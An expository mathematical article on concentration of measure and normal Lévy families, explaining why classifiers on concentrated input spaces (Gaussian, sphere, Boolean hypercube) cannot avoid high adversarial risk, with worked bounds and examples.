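# Normal Lévy families and the impossibility of robust learning in concentrated metric probability spaces

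## Adversarial examples, error regions and metric probability spaces

In many high-dimensional probability spaces, any set that holds a moderate share of the probability lies close to almost every other point. This property is called concentration of measure. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that if a classifier's inputs come from a concentrated space and it errs on, say, 1% of them, a small change to almost any input can produce an error. The proof depends only on the total probability of the inputs the classifier gets wrong, so better training or a different architecture cannot help unless it lowers the error rate.

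Normal Lévy families are the standard class of concentrated metric probability spaces. They include the uniform distribution on a sphere, the Gaussian distribution and strings of independent random bits. As the dimension grows, the change an adversary needs to cause an error shrinks relative to the typical distance between two inputs. Whether photographs and recorded speech behave this way can only be determined by measurement.

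### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to every input x in a set X. The true labelling function c gives the correct label of every input. Inputs are drawn at random from a probability measure μ, and the error ε of the classifier is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x). An adversarial perturbation moves x to a nearby input x′ to cause a wrong answer. The budget b is the largest distance the adversary may move an input.

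CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly let the adversary change each number by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses this limit for CIFAR-10. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after such a change, but an ordinary classifier may well label it a dog. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to such examples in 2014.

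The meaning of the budget depends on the choice of distance. In the CIFAR-10 case, the distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any one of their 3,072 numbers. A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has size 8/255 under this distance, but about 1.7 under Euclidean distance. For strings of bits, the usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ.

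### The enlarged error region

A metric probability space (X, d, μ) is a set X of inputs with a distance d and a probability measure μ on it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody also require that the enlargements defined below have a well-defined probability and that average distances between sets exist. These two technical conditions hold in the applications they have in mind.

The error region E is the set of inputs on which the classifier is wrong,

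E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)},

so that ε = μ(E). For any set A, the b-enlargement A_b consists of all points within distance b of A. An adversary with budget b can push x into a mistake when some point of E lies within distance b of x, which is to say when x belongs to E_b. (A point at distance exactly b can be an exception if E does not contain its own boundary; a marginally larger budget removes it.) The adversarial risk is therefore the measure of the enlarged error region:

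Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ b has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ] = μ(E_b).

At b = 0 this is just the ordinary error.

For example, let X be the eight strings of three bits, all equally likely, with the Hamming distance, and suppose the classifier is wrong only on 000. The error is 1/8. With one flip the adversary can reach 000 from 100, 010 and 001, so the adversarial risk at b = 1 is 4/8. At b = 2 it is 7/8, since only 111 is more than two flips away from 000, and at b = 3 it is 1.

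Adversarial risk depends on where a classifier's mistakes are as well as how many it makes. A classifier that is wrong on 000 and 001 has error 1/4 and adversarial risk 3/4 at b = 1. If the second mistake moves from 001 to 111, the error is still 1/4, but every string is now within one flip of a mistake and the risk is 1. For a given error, adversarial risk is therefore lowest when the set of mistakes grows as slowly as possible as b increases. The reformulation is useful because a lower bound on the growth of *any* set of that measure gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier with that error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends the reformulation because it separates the geometry of adversarial examples from the details of training a neural network.

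### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The formula above assumes one definition of the adversary's goal, and the literature has others. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted these definitions by what the new prediction h(x′) is compared with.

- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The new label is wrong for the new point.
- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The label has changed, whether or not either label is right.
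- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The new label differs from the true label of the original point.

Each condition defines an adversarial risk, the probability that some x′ within the budget satisfies that condition. Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change condition. Madry and colleagues used the corrupted-instance condition in their work on robust training. It suits a setting in which the learner receives a corrupted copy of x and has to recover the label of the original. Suggala and colleagues proposed a stricter hybrid, in which h(x′) must differ from both c(x) and c(x′).

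A change of 8/255 does not turn the cat picture into a picture of anything else, so c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance conditions are the same. If the classifier also labelled the original picture correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change condition is the same too. In general, when no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, the error-region and prediction-change conditions can disagree only on inputs the classifier already had wrong, so the error-region risk exceeds the prediction-change risk by at most ε.

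The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions of adversarial risk can give different values when a perturbation can change the true label. Suppose the inputs are strings of n random bits, the true label is the first bit, and the classifier outputs the first bit, so it is always right. An adversary who can flip one bit can change the prediction by flipping the first. The new prediction also differs from the original true label, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are both 1. The error-region risk is 0 because the new prediction is correct for the new string.

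The majority function is a less contrived problem than a single bit, and it behaves in much the same way. With n = 10,000 random bits, the number of ones falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so roughly 100 flips, 1% of the string, are enough to change the majority on nearly every input. A classifier that computes the majority perfectly is therefore extremely fragile in the prediction-change sense, even though its new prediction is still correct, because the flips change the true majority too.

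An adversary may also need fewer changes to reach the error region than to change the classifier's prediction. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied rules that output "yes" exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1, on random strings of 100 bits. One standard algorithm for learning such rules, FIND-S, begins with the rule that requires all 100 bits and drops a requirement whenever a positive training example violates it. Suppose the true rule requires 30 bits. A random string satisfies it about once in a billion draws, so the 7,232 training examples almost certainly include no positive one, and FIND-S never drops anything. The learned classifier outputs "no" for practically every string and is almost always right. To change its output to "yes", the adversary has to turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. But about 15 flips are enough to satisfy the true rule, and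 the classifier's "no" is then an error. In their experiments, for nearly all true rules of 20 bits or more, the average distance to an adversarial example was about half the length of the true rule under the error-region definition and about half the length of the learned rule under the other two.

So neither kind of risk bounds the other. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) describe the error-region and corrupted-instance notions as incomparable in general in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, but agree that they coincide for images and voice when perturbations are sufficiently small.

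The concentration theorem uses the error-region definition, under which a classifier that agrees with c everywhere has no adversarial examples. Its error region is empty, so the enlargement of that region is also empty and the adversarial risk is zero for every budget. The classifier must agree with c even on inputs of probability zero. Under a Gaussian distribution, a single misclassified point adds nothing to the error, but the ball of radius b around it has positive probability, and the adversary can move any input in that ball to the misclassified point.

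Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness are incompatible for certain learning problems, yet under the error-region definition perfect accuracy guarantees robustness. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that these results do not contradict each other, because the trade-off concerns the corrupted-instance definition of an adversarial example. The concentration theorem is about imperfect classifiers and does not apply when the error region E is empty.

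Applying the definition requires knowing the true label of the perturbed input, and for photographs nobody can write down c as a function. Experimenters therefore compute one of the other risks and assume that small perturbations preserve the true label, which seems safe at 8/255 but less so at larger budgets. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody accept this as a way to approximate the risk but keep it separate from the definition. Prescott and colleagues note that the definition also assumes each input has one correct label, so it does not cover problems in which the same input can carry different labels on different occasions.

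### From three special spaces to one theorem

The general theorem appeared in November 2018, after three groups had proved versions of it for particular spaces earlier that year.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 50 million points to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. A targeted search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

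They then proved that nearby errors are unavoidable for an imperfect model. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least 1/2, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the sets of a given measure that have the smallest enlargements. On the sphere these sets are caps, and in high dimension even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator, near which nearly all of the remaining area lies.

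Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, studied data generated by a smooth function of Gaussian noise. They used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in which half-spaces take the place of spherical caps. They counted a perturbation as adversarial if it changed the classifier's prediction. Their bounds therefore apply to the true labelling function as well as to learned classifiers, and a small perturbation that changes the prediction need not cause an error. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody observe that the same proof works for the error region.

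The third space was the Boolean hypercube, the uniformly random strings of n bits under the Hamming distance. Hamming balls are the slowest-growing sets in this space, and Diochnos and colleagues used them to derive explicit bounds. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, an adversary who may flip 1.17√n bits can raise the risk to 50% when n is large, and 2.34√n flips raise it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips. They noted that neither their bounds nor the earlier ones covered the distributions that generate images or voices.

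All three proofs replace the error region with the slowest-growing set of equal measure and compute how fast that set grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues saw that it is unnecessary to identify the slowest-growing set, because an upper bound on the concentration function is sufficient. This function is the largest probability that can remain outside the b-enlargement of a set of measure at least 1/2. Mathematicians had already obtained upper bounds on it for many spaces by other means, including differential geometry and martingale methods. The resulting theorem covers every concentrated space and recovers the three earlier results with the same dependence on n, but its constants are worse because it doesn't use the exact shape of the slowest-growing sets.

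### Notation

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different things, which can cause misreadings. From here on, as in the general theorem, ε is the error, b is the budget, and γ, the remaining safe mass, is an upper bound on the probability left outside E_b, so the adversarial risk is at least 1 − γ. With γ = 0.01, at most one input in a hundred is beyond the adversary's reach. The papers that estimate concentration from image data write α for the error and ε for the budget, so "ε = 8/255" in such a paper is a distance. α(b) is also the standard symbol for the concentration function.

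| Quantity | From here on | Prescott and colleagues | Diochnos and colleagues, hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | h | f | h |
| True labelling function | c | f* | c |
| Error | ε | α | μ |
| Budget | b | ε | r |

The word "robustness" also has different meanings in different papers. In the hypercube paper it means the average distance from a random input to the error region, while Prescott and colleagues use it for the probability that an input resists attack, which is one minus the adversarial risk.

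## The concentration function and normal Lévy families

The concentration function records the slowest growth possible for sets that hold at least half the probability. Ledoux (2001), in *The Concentration of Measure Phenomenon*, defines it as

α(b) = sup { 1 − μ(A_b) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }.

If α(b) = 0.02, then at least 98% of the probability lies within distance b of any set of measure at least 1/2, whatever its shape. (Ledoux's enlargements leave out points at distance exactly b. This makes a difference only for distances that move in steps, such as the Hamming distance.)

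In the earlier example of eight equally likely three-bit strings, the four strings with at most one 1 have total probability 1/2. One flip from these reaches every other string except 111, which has probability 1/8. No set of four or more strings can leave two strings out of reach, because it would have to exclude both of them and every string one flip from either, which is at least six strings in total. So α(1) = 1/8, and similar reasoning gives α(2) = 0.

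The concentration function α of any single space tends to zero as the distance grows. For some r, a ball of radius r holds more than 99% of the probability. Every set of measure 1/2 or more must meet this ball, so the set's 2r-enlargement contains the whole ball, and α(2r) is below 1%. But 2r may be as large as the distance between typical points, and then this bound is of no interest. A space is concentrated if α becomes small at distances much shorter than that between typical points.

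### The Gaussian distribution

Under the standard Gaussian distribution on n-dimensional space, the n coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The distance is Euclidean. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a set of measure Φ(a) has a b-enlargement of measure at least Φ(a + b), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A set of measure at least 1/2 has a ≥ 0, so its enlargement has measure at least Φ(b). The half-space of points with first coordinate at most 0 has exactly this growth, since its enlargement is the half-space with first coordinate at most b. Hence

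α(b) = 1 − Φ(b).

This gives α(1) = 0.159, α(2) = 0.023 and α(3) = 0.0013, whatever the dimension. In one dimension these values are unremarkable, because two random points are only about 1.1 apart on average. In n dimensions the typical distance between two points is about √(2n), while the enlargement needed to cover 99% of the probability stays at 2.33.

| Dimension n | Typical distance between two points | Enlargement that leaves 1% outside | Ratio |
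|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 2.33 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 141 | 2.33 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 2.33 | 0.16% |

### Functions that stay near their median

Concentration has an equivalent form in terms of functions, which explains why it is so common in high dimension. A function F is 1-Lipschitz if |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y, so that its value changes no faster than distance. A median of F is a number m such that F ≤ m with probability at least 1/2 and F ≥ m with probability at least 1/2. For every 1-Lipschitz function,

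Pr[ F > m + b ] ≤ α(b).

To prove this, let A be the set where F ≤ m, which has measure at least 1/2. F is at most m + b at any point within distance b of A, because it can rise by no more than b over that distance. So F exceeds m + b only outside A_b, which has measure at most α(b). The same argument applied to −F shows that F is less than m − b with probability at most α(b). Therefore, F lies within b of its median with probability at least 1 − 2α(b).

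The converse also holds. Suppose some function β(b) bounds Pr[F > m + b] for every 1-Lipschitz F with median m. Given a set A of measure at least 1/2, let F(x) be the distance from x to A, which is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. F is nonnegative and equals 0 on A, so 0 is a median. The probability outside A_b is Pr[F > b] ≤ β(b), so α(b) ≤ β(b). For the Gaussian distribution, Houdré and Marchal (2004), in *On the Concentration of Measure Phenomenon for Stable and Related Random Vectors*, credit Borell, and Sudakov and Tsirel'son, with the functional inequality, along with the estimate 1 − Φ(b) ≤ ½·exp(−b²/2).

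Now let F be the average of the n coordinates of a Gaussian point. Moving the point by a distance t changes the average by at most t/√n, since the largest change comes from spreading the movement equally over all coordinates. So √n·F is 1-Lipschitz, and

Pr[ |F| > t ] ≤ 2·(1 − Φ(t√n)).

With n = 10,000, the average lies within 0.02 of zero about 95% of the time. For an average, this is the law of large numbers, and a direct calculation gives it too. But the argument here depends only on how slowly F changes, so the same bound applies to nonlinear functions such as the length of the vector or its largest coordinate. Ledoux quotes Talagrand's observation that a random variable that depends smoothly on many independent variables, but not too much on any one of them, is essentially constant.

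"Constant" here means constant relative to the range of the function. The sum of 10,000 random signs, each +1 or −1, is typically about 100 away from zero, which is small compared with its maximum of 10,000. Concentration also does not determine where the median is. A separate calculation shows that the length of a Gaussian vector in 10,000 dimensions is close to 100, and concentration then implies that the length rarely differs from its median by more than 2 or 3. The mean can replace the median with little loss of precision, because for a 1-Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector the two differ by less than 0.8, whatever the dimension.

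Mikhail Gromov turned this into a measure of size called the observable diameter. It is the smallest length such that, for every 1-Lipschitz function on the space, some interval of that length contains the function's values except on a set of small, fixed probability. When that probability is 5%, the Gaussian space has observable diameter 3.92 in every dimension, although the space itself is unbounded.

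### Gaussian-type and exponential decay

Ledoux defines a space as having normal concentration if α(b) ≤ C·exp(−cb²) for some positive constants C and c, and exponential concentration if α(b) ≤ C·exp(−cb) for some such constants. The Gaussian distribution has normal concentration by the estimate above, but the two-sided exponential distribution on the line, with density ½·exp(−|x|), does not. Its negative half has measure 1/2, and the set outside the b-enlargement of that half has measure ½·exp(−b), which exceeds C·exp(−cb²) for large b, whatever the values of C and c.

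Expander graphs, which are networks with no bottlenecks, show how exponential decay arises. In such a graph, every set of at most half the vertices has at least κ times as many neighbours outside the set as vertices in it, for some fixed κ > 0. Let A contain half the vertices, and let B be the set of vertices more than k steps from A. Expanding B by k steps multiplies its size by at least (1 + κ)^k. The expanded set still does not meet A, so it contains at most half the vertices. Hence B contains at most ½·(1 + κ)^(−k) of all vertices. Each additional step reduces this bound by a constant fraction, whereas under Gaussian-type decay the fraction increases with each step.

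The difference between normal and exponential concentration is largest when the set has to come close to almost every point. With C = c = 1, all but one point in a thousand lie within a distance of 2.6 from the set under normal concentration, and within 6.9 under exponential concentration. For all but one point in a million, the distances are 3.7 and 13.8.

### Lévy families

Normal concentration is a property of one space, while a Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, usually indexed by dimension. Milman, in *Spaces of Large Dimension; Some Counter-Intuitive Results*, measures distance in each space as a fraction of its diameter, the largest distance between two points. The sequence is a Lévy family if, for every fixed fraction, the concentration function at that distance tends to zero as n grows. With distances already scaled, the condition is that α_n(b) → 0 for every b > 0. In a normal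 Lévy family the convergence has a definite rate:

α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·n·b²),

with the same constants k1 and k2 for every n.

The standard Gaussian distributions do not form even an ordinary Lévy family under plain Euclidean distance. Their concentration function at b = 1 is 0.159 in every dimension, so it never tends to zero. They become a normal Lévy family when all distances are divided by √n. An enlargement by b in the new distance is an enlargement by b√n in the old one, and therefore

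α_n(b) = 1 − Φ(b√n) ≤ ½·exp(−n·b²/2),

which is the definition with k1 = k2 = 1/2. The points themselves have not moved. The division keeps typical distances constant as n grows, at about 1.4, so that a fixed b refers to a fixed fraction of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues build this scaling into their list of examples, where the Gaussian has expected length 1. (Milman's rule does not apply literally to a Gaussian, whose diameter is infinite, but the typical distance serves the same purpose.)

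Without some rule of this kind, any sequence of spaces could be made into a Lévy family. The concentration function of each space falls to zero as the distance grows, so dividing the distances in the nth space by a large enough number would suffice. A claim that some kind of data forms a Lévy family therefore means little unless we know how the distance was scaled.

Noga Alon and Vitali Milman defined another class in their 1985 paper on eigenvalues and isoperimetric inequalities for graphs. A concentrated Lévy family satisfies

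α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·√n·b).

Mahloujifar and colleagues mention concentrated Lévy families in passing as having stronger concentration, but the condition is weaker. With t = b√n, the normal bound is k1·exp(−k2·t²) and the concentrated bound is k1·exp(−k2·t). Since t² ≥ t − 1/4 for all t, every normal Lévy family is also a concentrated one, with k1 replaced by k1·exp(k2/4). For n = 10,000, b = 0.1 and both constants equal to 1, the normal bound is exp(−100) and the concentrated bound is exp(−10). The weaker bound makes less difference to an adversary than one might expect from these values, because the distance needed to leave only a fixed fraction of points out of reach shrinks like 1/√n in both cases. The difference is that this distance grows faster for concentrated families as the fraction gets smaller.

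### Space, distance and measure together

High dimension alone does not produce concentration. If we keep the Gaussian distribution but set the distance between any two different points to 1, no set grows until b reaches 1, so α(b) = 1/2 for every smaller b. Changing the measure can also prevent concentration. If the probability splits equally between two clusters, α stays near 1/2 until b is about as large as the gap between them.

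A less artificial change is to measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, as experimenters do for CIFAR-10. This distance never exceeds the Euclidean one, so every set grows at least as fast as before, and the half-space in the first coordinate grows exactly as fast. The concentration function of the Gaussian is therefore still 1 − Φ(b), but typical distances are much shorter. Two random points in 10,000 dimensions differ by about 5.6 in their most different coordinate, while their Euclidean distance is about 141. An enlargement of 2.33, which leaves 1% outside, is now 41% of the typical distance instead of 1.6%.

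As n grows, the typical largest difference increases like 2√(ln n). Dividing distances by √(ln n) gives α_n(b) = 1 − Φ(b√(ln n)), which is at most ½·n^(−b²/2). This tends to zero for every positive b, so the sequence is a Lévy family, but a power of n decays much too slowly for the family to be normal. Changing the distance, while keeping the same points and probabilities, can therefore turn a normal Lévy family into an ordinary one.

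### Origins of the idea

Several of these ideas are much older than machine learning. Ledoux's slides, also titled *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, start with Émile Borel, who in 1914 gave the law of large numbers a geometric form in which nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies close to the central slice perpendicular to a main diagonal. Paul Lévy then used the isoperimetric inequality to show that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given half of it. He deduced that a continuous function with small local oscillations is almost constant on such a sphere. The usual citation is Lévy's 1951 book, *Problèmes concrets d'analyse fonctionnelle*, although Milman dates the observation to 1922.

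Milman turned Lévy's observation into a general method in the early 1970s, in a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem. The theorem states that every symmetric convex body of high dimension has slices that are almost round. The proof applies Lévy's observation to the function that measures the size of the body in each direction. Since this function is nearly constant on most of the sphere, there is a subspace throughout which it hardly varies, and the slice of the body by that subspace is nearly a ball.

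Ledoux traces the concentration function to Amir and Milman. Milman cites his 1983 paper with Gromov for the term "Lévy family" and his 1985 paper with Amir for "normal Lévy family." He describes these families as generalizing the law of large numbers in two ways, since the measure need not come from independent coordinates and the function need not be linear. Talagrand greatly extended the theory for product spaces in the 1990s, and Ledoux collected the methods in a 2001 monograph.

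### Sets smaller than one half

The value 1/2 in the definition of α is convenient because of its connection with medians, but a useful classifier errs on far fewer than half its inputs. The generalized concentration function covers sets of any measure ε:

h(ε, b) = inf { μ(A_b) : μ(A) ≥ ε }.

(The classifier is also written h, but takes a single argument.) At ε = 1/2, h(1/2, b) = 1 − α(b). Every classifier with error at least ε has adversarial risk at least h(ε, b). No better bound can hold for all such classifiers, because any measurable set is the error region of a classifier that disagrees with the true labels exactly on that set. The intrinsic robustness, 1 − h(ε, b), is the highest probability of resisting attack that any classifier with error at least ε could have.

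Ledoux proves that if α(b₀) < ε, then

h(ε, b₀ + b) ≥ 1 − α(b).

Let A be a set of measure at least ε, and let B be the set of points farther than b₀ from A. If B had measure at least 1/2, its b₀-enlargement would have measure at least 1 − α(b₀), which is greater than 1 − ε. This enlargement contains no point of A, so A would have measure less than ε, a contradiction. Hence B has measure below 1/2, and the b₀-enlargement of A has measure above 1/2. Enlarging that set by a further b leaves a set of measure at most α(b) outside.

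For the Gaussian distribution, h can also be computed exactly, because half-spaces grow slowest among sets of equal measure. For ε = 1%, h(0.01, b) = Φ(b − 2.33), so an enlargement of 2.33 brings a set of measure 1% to at least 50%, and one of 4.65 brings it to at least 99%. The function α falls below 1% just past 2.33, so Ledoux's inequality gives a lower bound of Φ(b) at an enlargement of 2.33 + b, which agrees with the exact formula. The inequality gives no bound for enlargements shorter than 2.33, whereas the exact formula gives at least 9% at b = 1 and 37% at b = 2.

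## How concentration turns a small error into a large adversarial risk

The general theorem applies Ledoux's inequality for small sets to the error region of a classifier. Take any classifier with error ε, and suppose that

ε > α(b1) and γ ≥ α(b2).

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the adversarial risk is then greater than 1/2 at budget b1 and at least 1 − γ at budget b1 + b2.

### The two steps of the proof

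This proof restates Ledoux's argument in terms of an adversary. If a budget of b1 left at least half of the inputs safe, the b1-enlargement of the safe set would have measure above 1 − ε, so it would contain a misclassified point. The adversary could then push some safe input into an error within budget b1, contradicting its safety. So the unsafe set E_{b1} has measure above 1/2, and increasing the budget by b2 leaves a safe set of measure at most α(b2) ≤ γ.

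We can check the theorem on the eight three-bit strings, for which α(1) = 1/8 and α(2) = 0. If a classifier is wrong on two of them, ε = 1/4 exceeds α(1), so the theorem gives a risk above 1/2 after one flip and at least 7/8 after two. Checking every possible pair of mistakes shows that the true minimum is 3/4 after one flip and 1 after two. If the classifier is wrong only on 000, then ε = α(1) and the risk after one flip is exactly 1/2, so the theorem needs the strict inequality ε > α(1).

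The condition on ε cannot be weakened in any space, because α(b1) is the exact error level above which every classifier's risk at b1 must exceed 1/2. If ε is below α(b1), some set A of measure at least 1/2 has a b1-enlargement that leaves out a set of measure greater than ε. A classifier that is wrong exactly on this left-out set has error greater than ε, but the adversary cannot reach a mistake from any point of A, so the risk at b1 is at most 1/2.

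For random strings of 10,000 bits, α(117) is just under 1%. A classifier with 1% error therefore has an adversarial risk above 50% when an adversary can flip up to 117 bits, and at least 99% when it can flip up to 234. Diochnos and colleagues derived the same figures from the exact shape of the slowest-growing sets.

### The best bound for a given error

The sharpest form of the bound uses the generalized concentration function:

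adversarial risk at budget b ≥ h(ε, b).

Mahloujifar and colleagues use this form in their later work on measuring concentration. The two-step theorem is weaker but easier to apply, because exact formulas for h are rare.

This bound is tight because any set can be an error region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) states that the intrinsic robustness equals 1 − h(ε, b). A classifier comes close to this limit if it mislabels every point in a set of measure at least ε that grows as slowly as possible, and labels all other points correctly.

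This construction uses the true labelling function c, and anyone who knew c could use it as the classifier and make no mistakes. The identity is therefore about which classifiers exist, and a learning algorithm may be unable to find one whose mistakes are so well placed. Zhang and Evans also point out that h stays the same however we label the inputs, although the labels affect which mistakes a learner is likely to make.

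Two Gaussian clusters of equal weight, one for each class, illustrate the problem. The true boundary runs midway between their centres. The slowest-growing set of small measure is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. Any sensible learner would classify those inputs correctly and make its mistakes near the boundary, where perturbed inputs from either cluster can reach them.

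The difference can be large. Suppose each cluster has standard deviation 1 in every direction and the centres are 6 apart. For an error of 1%, the far half-space begins about 2.05 beyond one centre. With a budget of 4, the adversary can reach it from 49% of inputs. A learner that places the boundary 0.95 too far to one side also has an error of 1%, but its mistakes lie in a strip between the clusters. The adversary can reach that strip from 91% of inputs.

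Assuming that any error region is possible favours the defender, because ruling out implausible regions can only raise the lower bound on adversarial risk. Zhang and Evans did this for CIFAR-10, using labels that many people had given to each test image. They considered only error regions whose images were about as ambiguous to people as the ones existing robust classifiers get wrong. For a classifier with 8% error and a budget of 8/255, the estimated limit on robustness fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best trained classifier at the time reached 66%.

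### The average distance to an error

Adversarial risk gives every input the same budget. An adversary might instead want to raise the error to some target ρ while moving inputs as little as possible on average. For this purpose Mahloujifar and colleagues define the target-error robustness

Rob_ρ = inf { ∫_S d(x, E) dμ(x) : μ(S) ≥ ρ }.

Here S is the set of inputs that end up misclassified, and the integral is the total distance moved, weighted by probability. Inputs outside S don't move, so they add nothing to the integral. When ρ = 1, every input must end up misclassified, and Rob_1 is the average distance from a random input to the error region.

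The cheapest choice of S is the set of inputs closest to E. If the adversarial risk at budget ℓ is exactly ρ, that set is E_ℓ, and the cost is

Rob_ρ = ρ·ℓ − ∫₀^ℓ μ(E_z) dz.

This is Lemma 3.3 in the paper. It is easier to understand in the form ∫₀^ℓ (ρ − μ(E_z)) dz. At each distance z, ρ − μ(E_z) is the share of inputs that the adversary intends to move but that are still farther than z from an error. Each of these must be moved a little farther, and adding up these small contributions over all z from 0 to ℓ gives the average distance moved. Any other choice of S would replace some inputs within distance ℓ with inputs beyond it, so the average distance would be at least as large.

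In the three-bit example with a single mistake at 000, suppose the target is ρ = 7/8, so ℓ = 2. Three strings need one flip and three need two, for an average of 9/8 over all eight strings. The formula also gives 7/8 × 2 − (1/8 + 4/8) = 9/8.

Combining the lemma with the two-step argument gives Theorem 3.5. If ε > α(b1) and 1 − ρ ≥ α(b2), then

Rob_ρ ≤ (1 − ε)·b1 + ∫₀^{b2} α(z) dz.

Up to distance b1, the enlarged error region already contains at least a fraction ε of inputs, so at most 1 − ε still have to move. This adds at most (1 − ε)·b1 to the average distance inputs must move. Beyond b1, the enlarged region holds more than half the probability, so after a further distance z, the fraction still outside is at most α(z). The integral adds up these fractions.

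Under the standard Gaussian distribution with ε = 1% and ρ = 1, b1 is just over 2.33 and the integral of α over all positive distances is about 0.40. The bound on the average distance is therefore about 2.70. The exact value for a half-space, the error region farthest away on average, is 2.33. The bound is larger entirely because its first term counts the full b1 even for inputs that reach an error sooner. Both values are far below the 4.65 needed to bring 99% of inputs within reach of an error, because many inputs are much closer to the error region than the farthest 1%.

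A target adversarial risk below 1 is useful when a distribution has heavy tails. If α(z) falls only as fast as 1/z, its integral over all distances is infinite, so the theorem gives no bound on the average distance needed to move every input into the error region. The average distance needed to reach a risk of 99% is still finite.

### Changing the prediction

The two-step argument works for any set of inputs E, whether or not they are mistakes. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that any undesired event can replace the error, and in an appendix they apply the argument to changes of prediction, which do not depend on the true labels.

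Suppose the classifier predicts each label with probability at most 1 − ε over random inputs, where 0 < ε ≤ 1/2. If α(b1) < ε/2 and α(b2) ≤ γ/2, then at least 1 − γ of inputs lie within b1 + b2 of an input with a different predicted label. To prove this, we first divide the labels into two groups so that the smaller group has total probability above ε/2 and at most 1/2, which is always possible. If one label has more than half the probability, the others form the smaller group. Otherwise, we can build the smaller group by adding labels one at a time, starting with the most common, until the total passes ε/2.

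By the two-step argument, all but γ/2 of inputs lie within b1 + b2 of the smaller group. The larger group has measure at least 1/2, so all but γ/2 of inputs lie within b2 of it. Therefore, at least 1 − γ of inputs lie within b1 + b2 of both groups. Each of these inputs has a label from one group and lies within that distance of an input with a label from the other.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) states this result in terms of a small number of sets, but the proof works for any number of labels as long as no single label is almost certain. For two equally common labels under the standard Gaussian, it shows that a budget of 3.25 is enough to change 99% of predictions, or 2.58 if the classifier divides the space by a flat boundary through the centre.

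### Reaching a chosen label

The same appendix covers an adversary who wants a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. If the classifier assigns the chosen label with probability above α(b1), then at least 1 − γ of inputs lie within b1 + b2 of an input with that label. The proof repeats the two-step argument with the region of the chosen label in place of E.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for inputs in the n-dimensional unit cube. The paper presents the targeted bound as new, although the 2018 appendix already had one for inputs drawn from the concentrated distribution itself. It adds a way to handle classes that have their own distributions.

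When the classifier's regions are measured by volume, α(b) ≤ exp(−πb²). Suppose the target label occupies at least a share V of the cube. Any budget above √(ln(1/V)/π) then brings more than half the cube within reach of that region. Increasing the budget by a further b leaves a volume of at most exp(−πb²) out of reach. If the probability density of the starting class never exceeds U, at most a share U·exp(−πb²) of that class is out of reach.

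For a target region with only 0.1% of the volume, the initial budget is about 1.48, whatever the dimension n. By comparison, two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart. If the adversary may change each coordinate by a fixed amount on average, the total budget grows like √n while the initial budget stays the same. Aiming for a particular label therefore adds almost nothing to the bound in high dimension.

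A class that fills only a tiny part of the cube must have a very high density there, which makes U large and may make the bound useless. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' own measurements suggest that real image classes are like this.

The argument so far concerns the classifier's output, whatever the true label of the perturbed input. If that output must also be wrong, the relevant set is the inputs to which the classifier already mistakenly gives the chosen label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that such mistakes must exist for each pair of classes. The two-step argument also requires their probability to exceed α(b1).

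### Concentration and stable true labels

We can also apply the argument to the true labels. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that calls every frog a bird and is right about everything else has an error of 10%. Its error region is exactly the set of frogs. If concentration forces every classifier with an error of 10% to have an adversarial risk of at least 99% at budget b, then at least 99% of all pictures must lie within distance b of a picture of a frog.

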